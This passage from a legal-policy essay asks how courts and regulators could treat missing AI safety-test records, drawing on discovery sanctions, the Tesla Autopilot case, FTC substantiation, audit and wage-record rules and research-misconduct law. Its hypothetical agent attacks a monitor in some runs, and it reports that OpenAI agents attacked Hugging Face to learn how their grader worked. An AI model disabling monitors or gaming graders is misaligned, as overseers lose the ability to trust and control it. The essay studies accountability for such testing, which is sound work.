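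Relevance may be harder to establish. The news organizations expected to find the alleged copying in the chats themselves, but a safety test is only indirect evidence of what an agent did on a customer's server. The customer would do better to argue that the transcripts show what the developer knew about the danger before it sold the agent. That argument would be strong if the agent had attacked the monitor in all 16 excluded runs.

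Courts can deal with the cost of producing long transcripts by starting with a sample. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment case, the employer's emails were on backup tapes that were expensive to restore. The court had the parties test a sample to estimate how useful the emails would be, then allowed a larger restoration and made the employee pay part of the cost. A judge in the server case could likewise order 20 transcripts drawn at random from the full list of 200, then order the rest if those 20 contradicted the system card.

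### Tests that companies say they never ran

A defendant can also answer a request by saying that it has no records. The claimants in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, who had developmental disabilities, sued over a tool that Idaho used to set their Medicaid budgets. They obtained its formula and data under court order and also asked for records of tests for accuracy and bias. The state confirmed that it had never carried out any such tests. That admission could help someone argue that an agency used an untested tool.

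In the harder case of *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination suit over software that screens job applicants, the plaintiffs asked for data from bias evaluations. Workday replied that its tool was "an algorithm, not a model" and that no such data existed. The plaintiffs pointed out that Workday's fact sheet described statistical testing for bias in the same tool. Cen and colleagues report that the court accepted Workday's answer without further inquiry. They warn that such rulings encourage companies to avoid testing, since companies that don't test create no records that could be used against them. The court could at least have asked for a sworn explanation of the testing described in the fact sheet.

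Workday also withheld internal audits, arguing that its lawyers had directed them, and said it no longer had access to the dataset used in one. The judge asked for more written argument on whether the lawyers' involvement protected the audits from disclosure. An AI developer could make the same claim about safety tests that its lawyers commissioned. If courts accept that claim, the most revealing tests may be the hardest to obtain, because a company worried about liability is likely to involve its lawyers early.

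### Lost evidence under Rule 37(e)

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party has lost electronic data that it should have kept for a lawsuit. It does not cover tests that nobody recorded or transcripts that a developer still has and refuses to produce. A judge works through these questions:

| Question | In the server test | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the party have a duty to preserve the data when it lost them? | The developer deleted the transcripts after it could reasonably expect the customer to sue | The rule does not apply |
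| Did it lose the data because it failed to take reasonable steps? | Nobody turned off the automatic deletion schedule | The rule does not apply |
| Are the data impossible to restore or replace through further discovery? | No backup exists, and other logs don't show what the agent did | The claimant gets the restored or replacement data instead |
| Did the loss prejudice the other side? | The customer has no other way to check the 16 excluded runs | The judge cannot order measures to cure prejudice |
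| Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the data? | An employee deleted the transcripts so that the customer couldn't use them | The judge cannot order an adverse inference, dismissal or default judgment under the rule |

If the judge finds prejudice but no intent, any remedy must go no further than necessary to cure it. For example, the judge could let the customer's lawyer tell the jury about the deletion, or stop the developer from using a summary of the lost transcripts. If the judge finds intent, the customer doesn't have to prove prejudice separately. The judge may then tell the jurors that they may or must presume the transcripts were unfavorable to the developer.

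The duty to preserve evidence comes from court decisions about foreseeable lawsuits, so breaking another retention rule does not automatically lead to sanctions. A developer could breach the ten-year commitment in Europe's code of practice and still have had no duty to keep the transcripts for this customer's case. The breach also would not prove that the developer's efforts to preserve evidence for that case were unreasonable.

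If a developer offers to replace lost data by running the test again, the judge should ask whether the customer wanted the data to prove a general rate or to show what happened in particular runs.

### Why carelessness is not enough

Before the current version of Rule 37(e) took effect in December 2015, federal courts disagreed about whether carelessly losing evidence could justify an adverse inference. In *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge* (2002), the appeals court for New York and neighboring states held that it could, because each party should bear the risk of its own negligence. Other courts required bad faith.

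The committee that drafted the 2015 amendment expressly rejected *Residential Funding*. It reasoned in its note that someone who destroys evidence to keep it out of a lawsuit probably expects the evidence to be harmful, so a court can reasonably infer that it was. Carelessness does not support the same inference, because the lost data might have helped either side. An adverse inference could therefore give the claimant a greater advantage than the data would have. The committee was also concerned that companies, fearing severe sanctions, were spending heavily to keep far more data than they needed.

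The committee's reasoning is convincing as a way to work out what the lost transcripts contained, but less convincing as a way to make companies keep them. A developer that fails to fix its deletion system may lose both favorable and unfavorable transcripts, but the loss hurts the customer more because the customer bears the burden of proof. The EU directive puts more weight on incentives, and its presumption requires no proof of intent.

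The difference could matter in the New York Times case. In July 2026, the news organizations asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT conversations and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their work (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They rely on the April testimony of an OpenAI witness, Vincent Monaco. Crane-Newman's *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI* reports that the plaintiffs want financial penalties and special jury instructions, but that the public filing blacks out what Monaco admitted. Her article appeared in the New York Daily News, one of the plaintiffs.

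OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). In August it told the court that it had not violated a preservation order or misrepresented its ability to search, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026). Moreno adds that the sanctions could stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats in its defense.

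For the deleted chats, the plaintiffs have a strong argument that OpenAI's duty to preserve relevant logs began no later than the lawsuit. The court would also have to decide whether the surviving chats can replace the deleted ones, which is doubtful if the two groups differ. Intent would probably be the hardest point, because a company that deletes a chat at a user's request is not necessarily trying to keep it from a newspaper. Rule 37(e) would not apply to the allegation about search tools unless the data were later lost, because that allegation concerns data that OpenAI allegedly could have found.

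### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how hard it can be to tell lost evidence from evidence that a company has failed to find. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. The car hit a parked vehicle and then two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla.

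After a serious crash, the car's computer normally gathers its data into a file called a snapshot package and sends it to Tesla. The company can use the file to make a video of what Autopilot detected and how it responded. The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data and video in May 2023. According to the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), Tesla found some camera footage and diagnostic logs but said it could not find the snapshot under either of the ID numbers it used to index such files. It concluded that the car had never sent one. In May 2024, it told the court that it had no further log data.

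The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers. The plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024, and both sides inspected them together in October. Tesla extracted some additional logs but not the snapshot. The plaintiffs' experts then recovered the whole package and found evidence that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla admitted that it had possessed the data since discovery began.

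The plaintiffs' lawyers had help from greentheonly, a hacker who recovers data from damaged Teslas. FlowingData (2025) quotes a Washington Post account that he found the key data, marked for deletion, within minutes of opening a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's contents. Electrek (2025), drawing on the trial transcript, reports that the car uploaded the file within about three minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Electrek also accuses Tesla of years of deception, which goes well beyond what the judge found.

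The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla or to treat it as established that Autopilot was defective. Bloom refused in April 2025. She did not find enough evidence that Tesla had meant to withhold or destroy the data, and she described its conduct as a "negligent failure" to locate and produce evidence in time. She also found that the delay had not harmed the plaintiffs' case, because their experts had already used the data and the trial was three months away. She ordered Tesla to pay the legal and expert costs related to the recovered data.

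Bloom applied Rule 37(b), which covers disobeying discovery orders. Rule 37(e) would not have helped the plaintiffs, because it applies only when lost evidence cannot be replaced, and they had recovered everything. If the highway patrol had scrapped the computers and Tesla had accidentally erased the copy on its servers, the plaintiffs would have lost important evidence for good, and a finding of negligence would still not have allowed an adverse inference. Bloom could have let them tell the jury about the loss, but that might have been a poor substitute for a video of what Autopilot detected.

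The sanction also did little to encourage better searches. Tesla had to pay for work that its own failure had made necessary, which it had already offered to do. A company that expects only to repay an opponent's costs if caught has little financial reason to look harder. Even a finding of deliberate misconduct may not lead to much more. Electrek reports that in October 2025 a judge in another Florida lawsuit over a death found that Tesla had willfully or deliberately disregarded two court orders, and ordered it to pay legal fees and costs.

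The plaintiffs in *Benavides* had a second copy of the evidence inside the car. A customer injured by an AI agent may have logs on their own server of what the agent did, but will rarely have a copy of the developer's safety tests. If the developer says it can't find the test transcripts, the customer has no computer like the car's to inspect.

### What the jury heard and decided

The dispute over the data came up again at the trial in July 2025. *Plaintiffs' Expert Says Tesla Deleted Data From Crashed Car* (Bolado, 2025) reports that an expert for the plaintiffs told jurors Tesla had deleted data from the car after the crash. According to a summary by the law firm Singleton, a Tesla software manager said the data had probably been deleted or moved by accident but could not explain how. Jurors could therefore consider the missing data even though Bloom had refused to decide the case on that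 basis.

In August, the jury found Tesla 33% liable for the crash and responsible for $243 million in compensatory and punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reports that the jury held Tesla significantly responsible because its technology had failed, even though the driver admitted that his phone had distracted him. According to an earlier Fortune article, Bloom had allowed the plaintiffs to seek punitive damages because she thought a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life in developing its product and pursuing profit.

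Neither explanation concerns the missing data, so the verdict is not evidence that juries punish companies for losing records. The contents of the recovered file are a separate matter. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* describes the data as key evidence and reports that the hacker used it to make a video of Autopilot plotting a path through Angulo's truck. The hacker did not testify.

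Tesla said the verdict was wrong and that it planned to appeal, according to The Spokesman-Review. On August 29, 2025, it asked Bloom to order a new trial, throw out the award or greatly reduce it. The plaintiffs' lawyers had revealed in a filing the week before that Tesla could have settled the case for $60 million.

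## Substantiation, audit papers and wage records: rules that put the burden on the record-keeper

Under Rule 37(e), a company that loses its records through carelessness alone does not face an adverse inference. But under three other American rules, which cover advertising, financial audits and unpaid wages, a missing record counts against the party that should have had it, even if nobody meant to hide anything.

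### Support for an advertising claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the U.S. consumer protection agency, requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2011) traces how the rule developed after the agency's 1972 decision in *Pfizer*. In 1974 the FTC held that making an objective claim without a reasonable basis was deceptive, and in 1977 it added that a company making a product claim is also claiming to have one.

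A company can therefore break the rule with a claim that turns out to be true. In a policy statement appended to its *Thompson Medical* decision, the FTC (1984) explains that consumers would be less likely to rely on a claim if they knew the advertiser had no reasonable basis for it. The claim must matter to consumers' decisions, but the FTC need not prove that anyone was injured (Fair, 2019).

The amount of support a company needs depends on its claim. A company that says "tests prove" must have at least the support it advertises. If an ad mentions no evidence, the FTC considers the type of claim and product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefits of a true one, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts consider reasonable. Safety claims usually need "competent and reliable scientific evidence," according to FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for small businesses.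 *Advertising and Marketing Standards*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, advises that tests should fit the specific claim and that results should be statistically significant at the 95% level.

Suppose the developer in the server example writes on its product page, "Tests show that our agent tries to disable monitoring in fewer than 5% of runs." It counted 6 attempts in 184 runs, or 3.3%. But if the true rate were 5%, 184 runs would produce 6 or fewer attempts about 18% of the time, so the result falls well short of Kelley Drye's threshold. "About 3% of runs in a simulated server" would be easier to defend, if the developer had a good reason to exclude the other 16 runs.

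It is less certain that the FTC would treat a system card as advertising. The policy statement is about advertisers and ad agencies, and a developer could argue that the card is a technical report. That argument would be weaker if the developer repeated the figure in its sales material.

The rule also does not specifically require transcripts. A developer might offer a spreadsheet of verdicts as its reasonable basis. The FTC could respond with expert testimony that a score is unreliable until someone has checked it against the logs, and the tau-Bench study would support that testimony.

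### Later evidence and withheld evidence

Under the policy statement, the FTC may consider evidence produced after a claim was made when it decides whether to bring a case, whether the company's original support was adequate, and how broad an order to impose. It will not accept a new test as a substitute for support that the company never had. If the developer ran 2,000 new tests and found the claimed rate of 3%, the agency might drop the matter, but the developer would still have broken the law if it had never run the original test.

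These limits apply only when the FTC alleges a lack of support. If it alleges that the claim is false, the date of the evidence doesn't affect whether a party can introduce it.

The statement does not set a retention period. A developer that deleted its transcripts before the FTC asked for them would need other evidence that it had adequate support when it published the figure. Withholding transcripts is also risky, because the FTC's procedural rules can bar a company from introducing evidence at trial that it should have produced in response to a subpoena.

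### The FTC's 2026 inquiry into AI companies

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, report that the inquiry also covers METR, the research organization that had examined OpenAI's transcripts.

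The FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, on October 14. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cites an unnamed source who said that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

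On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that people at other AI companies received similar demands. When that report was published on November 4, the FTC had announced no legal action against Anthropic or OpenAI.

The inquiry may not rest on the substantiation rule. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes the inquiry as covering alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. The request for marketing materials would fit a substantiation case, but also an allegation that a company made a false statement. The request about safeguards would fit an unfairness case, in which the FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid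 and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, notes that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations.

The inquiry could extend to evaluation records, whatever its legal basis. According to Curi's source, the FTC will later send demands to outside AI organizations. If METR receives one, the agency could ask for METR's private report to OpenAI, which quoted more of the models' reasoning than the public version did. A company that lets in an outside investigator may therefore create a second set of evidence that the government can demand.

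FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs showed AI systems following instructions and not acting on their own, according to Infobae. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their grader worked. Outsiders would need the logs to judge which account is right.

Safety claims are also in dispute in state courts. On October 14, eight states sued OpenAI, accusing it of promoting ChatGPT as safe despite design choices that endangered children and other vulnerable people, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties and orders against misleading claims about ChatGPT's safety.

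### Audit papers and the presumption that work was not done

Accountants who audit a company's books keep audit documentation, also called working papers, which records their procedures, evidence and conclusions. California set rules for these papers in 2002, when it added section 5097 to its Business and Professions Code. Under the text published by FindLaw, the papers must allow a reviewer with relevant knowledge, and no previous connection to the audit, to understand what the auditors did and found and to identify who did the work and who reviewed it. Accountants must keep the papers for at least seven years, and longer if an investigation or lawsuit is under way.

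If the audit papers do not document a procedure, test, piece of evidence or conclusion, the law presumes that the accountant did not carry out that part of the audit. The presumption covers only the undocumented parts and applies whatever the reason for the gap. It shifts the burden of persuasion to the accountant, who can rebut it by a preponderance of the evidence but loses on the point if the evidence is evenly balanced.

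Under a similar rule for the server test, if the developer had the transcripts and verdicts for the 184 counted runs but no record of anyone examining the other 16, a court would presume that nobody had examined those 16. It would not presume that the developer had skipped the whole test. The developer could rebut the presumption with a dated email in which an engineer described each crash.

### How the federal audit standard differs

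The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies, considered copying California's presumption in 2003. The explanation attached to *AS 1215* (2004), the PCAOB's audit documentation standard, describes the objections. Some commenters feared that courts and other regulators would treat the presumption as a rule of evidence in their own proceedings. They also thought it inappropriate for a professional standard to set how much weight courts give different kinds of evidence.

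Under the proposal, an oral explanation without documents would also have been insufficient. Commenters argued that this would make the presumption effectively impossible to rebut. The PCAOB removed the words "rebuttable presumption" but kept the restriction on oral explanations. It insists on documentation because a missing record casts doubt on whether the auditors did the work, and because even the audit team may later struggle to know what it did.

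If it appears that auditors may have skipped a procedure, the PCAOB's standard requires them to show with "persuasive other evidence" that they did enough. An oral explanation alone does not meet this requirement, though it may clarify written evidence. California's law sets no such limit, so an accountant with a credible memory but no paperwork might rebut the presumption there and still fail under the PCAOB's standard. The PCAOB's approach seems better suited to safety tests, because an employee may sincerely remember checking the crashed runs but not what happened in each one, and may also want to protect the company.

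Several other parts of the standard would help with the server test. The version of PCAOB's *AS 1215* that takes effect on December 15, 2026, requires auditors to keep information that contradicts their conclusions on significant matters. An equivalent rule for AI would cover the results from an earlier version of the model that attacked the monitor in 20% of runs. Auditors must assemble the complete file within 14 days of releasing their report, down from 45 days in the 2004 version. After that they may add to the file but not delete anything, and each addition must show the date, author and reason.

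One exception in the 2004 explanation allows auditors to leave out information that first seemed to contradict their conclusions but proved incorrect, if they resolved the contradiction satisfactorily. A developer could use a similar exception to discard the 4 verdicts that its employee reversed. A rule for AI tests should require developers to keep such verdicts, since an outsider may want to check whether the employee was right.

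### Wage records and the estimate of unpaid hours

In the wage case, the employer sometimes credited a worker with as much as 56 minutes a day less than its time clocks recorded. Employees sued for overtime, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that they first had to prove they had done work the employer had not properly paid for. They could then show the amount with evidence supporting a "just and reasonable inference."

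The employer must then produce evidence of the precise amount of work, or evidence that the employee's estimate is unreasonable. If it does neither, the court may award damages based on an approximate figure. An employer that failed to keep the records required by federal wage law cannot complain that the figure is imprecise.

Murphy (1946), in *Anderson et al. v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co*, explained that denying an employee's claim for lack of proof of the exact hours worked would reward employers for keeping no records. The court restated the *Mt. Clemens* test in 2016, as the law firm Coffield PLC describes in *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co*.

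Suppose a factory worker is paid for 40 hours a week but has to arrive early every day to set up her machine. Her overtime rate is $30 an hour. She testifies that the setup takes 30 minutes, and two coworkers confirm it. Over 50 weeks of five days, that comes to

$$0.5 \times 5 \times 50 = 125 \text{ hours}$$

or $3,750. The employer kept no record of when she started work.

The employer might find data from the factory door showing that she arrived only 18 minutes before her shift on average. That would reduce the total to 75 hours, or $2,250. Or it might prove that the night shift set up the machine every Friday, which would leave 100 hours, or $3,000. If it produces nothing, the court may award the full $3,750 even though she probably did not work exactly 30 extra minutes every day. But if she cannot show that she did any unpaid work, she gets nothing, however poor the employer's records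 are.

The same reasoning could help the customer whose server failed. Suppose the developer failed to keep transcripts it had a legal duty to keep, and a former engineer testifies convincingly that the agent attacked the monitor in about 12 of the 16 excluded runs. A court could accept 12 as a reasonable estimate unless the developer produced better evidence. With the 6 attacks the developer counted, the total would be 18 in 200, or 9%. Without the engineer's testimony or similar evidence, the court would have no basis for an estimate.

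### Who would owe the duty for an AI test

The table applies each rule to the server test as if it covered AI evaluations.

| Rule | Who owes the duty now | What a missing record would establish | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC substantiation | Companies that make objective advertising claims | The developer lacked adequate support for the 3% figure, if it has no other evidence | Whether the figure is correct |
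| California section 5097 | Accountants licensed in California | The developer did not do the undocumented parts of the test, unless it proves otherwise | How the agent behaves |
| *Mt. Clemens* | Employers covered by federal wage law | An approximate number of attacks, based on the claimant's evidence | Whether there were any attacks, which the claimant must prove |

Only the FTC's rule can already apply to an AI developer, and only if the agency treats the statement as an advertising claim. The other two would need a new law requiring developers to make and keep the relevant records. The state laws on frontier AI do not require this. If a developer had no duty to save its test transcripts, it would be unfair to presume from their absence that it skipped the test.

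Accounting also differs in that an outside professional must document the audit, whereas AI developers often test their own models. The closest equivalent would be for Illinois to presume that the auditors it will require from 2028 did not check anything missing from their working papers. Applying the presumption to a developer's own tests would be a bigger change, but a developer has a stronger interest in the result than an outside auditor does, so the case for insisting on a record is at least as strong.

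A legislature would be better placed than an industry body to create such a presumption. A professional standard that tried to settle how courts should treat missing evidence could draw objections similar to those against the PCAOB's proposal. A statute could define the presumption's effect in court and specify how long developers must keep their records. It should also exempt from the presumption any records that a developer lawfully deleted at the end of that period.

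### What would count as an adequate record

Accountants know in advance that their papers must make sense to an experienced outsider. The state AI laws set no comparable standard for evaluation logs. *STREAM* and *Evaluation Cards* help developers decide what to report, but a developer can report a test well and still delete the transcripts. New York's abandoned testing clause, which would have required enough detail to replicate a test, came closer to such a standard.

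Before running a test, a developer needs to know whether a gap in its records, such as the missing timestamps in OpenAI's transcripts, would lead a court to presume that the developer skipped part of the work.

A rule for AI developers could adapt the accounting test by requiring records detailed enough for an experienced evaluator with no connection to the developer to understand how the evaluation was run and how its results produced the published number. For the server test, those records would include all 200 transcripts, the reason for each exclusion and the name of the employee who changed the 4 verdicts.

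Some commenters told the PCAOB that recording every conversation and preliminary conclusion would be impractical. Developers have less reason to object, because a harness can save most of the record automatically. Storage costs money, and people would still have to write down their own decisions, but those in the server test would fill only a few pages.

### From an undocumented test to a dangerous model

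None of these rules supports presuming that a model is dangerous because its test records are missing. Under Section 5097, missing documentation raises a presumption that the accountant did not perform the procedure, but not that the audited company's accounts are false. Likewise, even proof that the developer never ran the server test would not show whether the agent leaves the monitors alone.

A presumption that the test was not done could still have serious consequences if other laws required the test. For example, a legislature could forbid the release of certain models until the developer has run a specified test. A regulator could then stop a release because the required record was missing, without having to prove that the model was dangerous. If the developer had not yet released the model, it could fix the problem by running the test again and keeping the transcripts.

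The presumption could also strengthen laws against misleading statements, such as California's SB 53. If a court presumed from missing transcripts that the server test had never taken place, the developer would have to prove that it had or face a penalty for publishing a result without running a test. Anyone claiming that the agent had attacked monitors, or that the true rate was 13%, would still need separate evidence.

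## Missing raw data in science: a journal, misconduct inquiries and the EPA

Scientific papers, like system cards, report conclusions drawn from records that most readers never see. A journal that can't get the raw data can refuse to publish the paper without proving misconduct, but a university needs proof of misconduct to punish the author. If a regulator ignores a sound study because its raw data are unavailable, people may be left exposed to something harmful.

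### An editor's request for raw data

Miyakawa (2020), editor-in-chief of the journal *Molecular Brain*, reports in *No raw data, no science* that he had handled 180 manuscripts by September 2019. For 41 of them, he asked for raw data before sending the paper to reviewers. He wanted the measurements for each sample and the complete images from western blots, a method of detecting proteins.

Authors withdrew 21 of the 41 manuscripts without sending any data. They resubmitted the other 20, but Miyakawa rejected 19 because the data were insufficient. He sent the remaining paper to reviewers and accepted it. Authors therefore did not provide adequate supporting data for 40 of the 41 manuscripts when asked.

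Miyakawa asked for data only when the results looked "too beautiful to be true," for example because an effect was huge or a small number of samples varied suspiciously little. The 98% rate therefore does not describe scientists in general, or even the journal's authors as a whole. He did not request data for the other 139 manuscripts. If all of them had complete data, the failure rate across the 180 would be 22%.

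The missing data also don't prove fabrication. Some authors may not have wanted to gather all their files, and others may have preferred a journal that didn't require them. Miyakawa had also requested exact statistical results and corrections for multiple tests, which might have put a few authors off. He doubts that many were saving the data for later papers, since most of what he requested was images with little further use. He suspects that some of the data never existed, but writes that "we really cannot know" how many manuscripts contained fabricated data.

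He nevertheless offers a rough estimate that more than a quarter of the 180 manuscripts may have involved fabrication. The estimate comes from two Twitter polls that asked researchers to guess, and he calls it casual speculation. It deserves little weight because the respondents had not seen the manuscripts.

The data that authors did send are more informative than the withdrawals, because they revealed faults without requiring a guess about why other authors had sent nothing. In seven of the rejected manuscripts, the raw data did not match the reported results. In two cases, Miyakawa found duplicated images or inappropriate cutting and pasting. An editor who had accepted the summaries would have missed these faults.

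Fourteen of the 40 manuscripts later appeared in other journals. Twelve of those were in journals that require or recommend sharing data with readers on request, so Miyakawa wrote to their authors. Ten did not respond and one declined. The last sent one sample for each condition instead of six. Once a paper is in print, its author has little to lose by ignoring such a request. An AI developer would be in a similar position after releasing a model, so a regulator would do better to require the evaluation record before release than to rely on a promise to share it later.

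Since March 2020, *Molecular Brain* has in principle required every author to deposit their data before publication. Editors can approve exceptions, for example to protect confidential personal information, and the paper must explain them. Applying the rule to everyone matters because a careful fabricator will produce results that look ordinary. In the invented server test, a rate of 3% looks plausible, so an auditor who asked for transcripts only when a result seemed too good would probably never ask for the 200 transcripts behind it.

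Even complete data may not be enough to check a result. *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges* repeated calculations from 25 psychology articles whose authors had shared their data. The researchers reproduced the results they had chosen to check in 15 articles, six of them only with the original authors' help. The main obstacle was unclear reporting of the analysis, and the remaining errors did not appear to affect the articles' conclusions. A complete evaluation record therefore includes the calculation as well as the transcripts.

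### When missing records count as evidence of misconduct

A finding of research misconduct harms a scientist far more than a rejected paper does, so it requires more proof. In the United States, federal rules govern misconduct in research supported by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health. The rules define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

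Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require the researcher's institution or the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to prove that the researcher departed significantly from accepted practice in the field and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence.

Destroying research records counts as evidence of misconduct if the institution shows that the researcher did it intentionally or knowingly after learning of the allegations. Refusing to hand over records that the researcher claims to have also counts. Neither creates a presumption like California's for undocumented audit work, so the institution must still prove its whole case.

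The decision-maker must consider any credible evidence of honest error or a difference of opinion that the researcher presents. The researcher must prove any affirmative defense, meaning a separate reason the accusation should fail.

Suppose a university accuses a biologist of inventing measurements from 12 mice, and her notebook is missing. If she shredded it a week after learning of the accusation, that is evidence against her. But if a flood ruined it a year earlier, the loss fits neither situation in which the rule counts missing records as evidence of misconduct. The university would then need other evidence that she invented the numbers, and she could support her account with purchase records for the mice or files from the measuring equipment.

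Miyakawa imagines a less sympathetic researcher who responds to a request with "Oops, hard disk got broken!" This excuse also falls outside both situations unless the university can show that the researcher destroyed the disk after learning of the allegations. But HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), which explains the current rule, states that the list of situations is not exhaustive. A university may draw an adverse inference from other facts if appropriate, perhaps because the disk failed on the day the university asked for the files.

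The wording is new, but the 2005 version, as reproduced by FindLaw, also named the "absence of" adequate research records as possible evidence of misconduct if the institution established certain conditions. In 2023 HHS proposed deleting the section on evidence because other parts of the rule covered the same standards. Commenters objected, and HHS restored the section in revised form. The revised rule applies to allegations institutions receive on or after January 1, 2026. Earlier allegations stay under the 2005 version unless the researcher and the institution both choose the new one.

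Dropping "absence" from the text appears to help a researcher who never kept records, though HHS still allows universities to respond. The change protects people who lost data innocently, but it can also reward keeping no records, as with AI developers.

The rule also requires institutions to take custody of research records, which makes the records harder to destroy later and reduces the need to infer what lost files contained. A regulator opening an inquiry into an AI developer could likewise copy the transcripts and system logs before asking anyone to explain them. The misconduct rule itself would rarely apply to a developer's safety tests, since it covers biomedical and behavioral research with Public Health Service support.

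### The EPA's rule on unavailable data

The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses scientific studies to decide how much of a pollutant is safe. In 2018 it proposed to stop relying on important studies unless the underlying data were publicly available. The proposal and a 2020 revision together drew nearly one million public comments.

The final version, EPA's *Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions* (2021), was narrower. It covered dose-response data, which show how the amount of exposure relates to an effect such as illness. The agency would give greater consideration to "pivotal" studies, those that determined a major regulation's requirements, if independent experts could reanalyze their data. Data still qualified if experts could read them only under restricted access, an arrangement similar to gated access for AI records.

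If privacy or technical obstacles made a study's data unavailable, the EPA's administrator could exempt the study. Otherwise the agency would give it "lesser consideration," though the rule did not specify how much less. The EPA said it was not categorically excluding any study. But a federal judge later read the rule as barring pivotal studies whose data were unavailable for other reasons, unless the administrator exempted them.

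Supporters argued that outsiders with the data could find errors and test whether a study's conclusions depended on questionable assumptions. Some pointed to EPA regulations or risk assessments that they said had relied on incorrect data. The agency also doubted that journals' policies were enough. It cited a review of 1,072 articles published after journals had adopted data-sharing policies, in which data availability averaged 35% and ranged from 0% to 83% depending on the journal. In another study, researchers could get the data and code for only 44% of 204 computational papers in *Science*.

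Those figures support checking whether data are available, but they also show how much research might be discounted if they are not. The figures come from other fields, so the share for pollution studies could be different. They also give a reason not to treat missing data as a sign of fraud, since data are often missing even in journals that ask authors to share them.

The main objection was that many sound health studies depend on confidential medical records. The U.S. District Court for the District of Montana (2021) explains that federal law generally prohibits disclosing such records when they could identify the participants. The risk is greatest in studies of small populations or people with unusual health conditions, where a few details may reveal who someone is. For some older studies, the data no longer exist in a usable form. Critics pointed out that scientists can check this research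 in other ways, including peer review.

Restricted access would answer part of the objection. A researcher could let an outside expert analyze patient records in a secure room if the law and the participants' consent allowed it. Restricted access would not help with lost data, and the plaintiffs in the Montana case identified scientists whose dose-response data could not be made available for independent checking.

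Commenters also feared that the rule would favor regulated companies. If a confidential hospital study found harm at a low dose and a company's published data did not, discounting the hospital study could lead to a weaker limit on pollution. The EPA denied that its approach would produce a systematic bias. In principle, the rule could also disadvantage companies, because they often claim that their pesticide data are confidential. When commenters raised this, the EPA said that environmental statutes would override the rule if they conflicted, so pesticide regulators could keep using data that the law required them to consider.

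The EPA quoted its Science Advisory Board's support for sharing data. The court quoted the board's criticism, from the same date, that the proposal was inconsistent with a scientific method "that requires all credible data be used." The two positions are compatible, since a regulator can encourage researchers to share data without discounting every study whose data can't be shared.

### How the court vacated the rule

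The EPA issued the rule on January 6, 2021, effective immediately. *Court Grants EPA's Motion to Vacate and Remand Final Rule* (Campbell and Hutton, 2021) reports that the Environmental Defense Fund and two other groups sued on January 11.

Judge Brian Morris found on January 27 that the EPA's rule was substantive rather than procedural because it "determines outcomes rather than process." It set how officials must weigh evidence and removed their discretion to give two studies equal weight. He therefore held that the rule could not take effect without the usual 30-day delay. He noted that his reasoning also cast significant doubt on the rule's sole legal basis, the EPA's "housekeeping" authority to manage its internal affairs.

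By then President Biden had taken office, and his administration asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana to vacate the rule. The plaintiffs did not oppose the request, and the court granted it on February 1, less than four weeks after the rule was issued. EPA's *Implementation of Vacatur* records that the agency's new administrator signed the formal removal on May 24.

The Montana court never decided whether discounting studies with unavailable data is good science. A legislature with clear authority could pass a similar rule for AI tests, and the court's decision would not settle whether that rule was wise.

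The judge considered how the rule would affect research. Scientists told him they would have to redesign studies and revise grant applications, and a former National Institutes of Health official said research unlikely to influence the EPA was less likely to receive funding. A rule about how to weigh evidence can therefore affect which studies researchers conduct. If AI regulators discounted tests run on confidential systems, researchers would have less reason to run them.

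### Reassuring results and warnings

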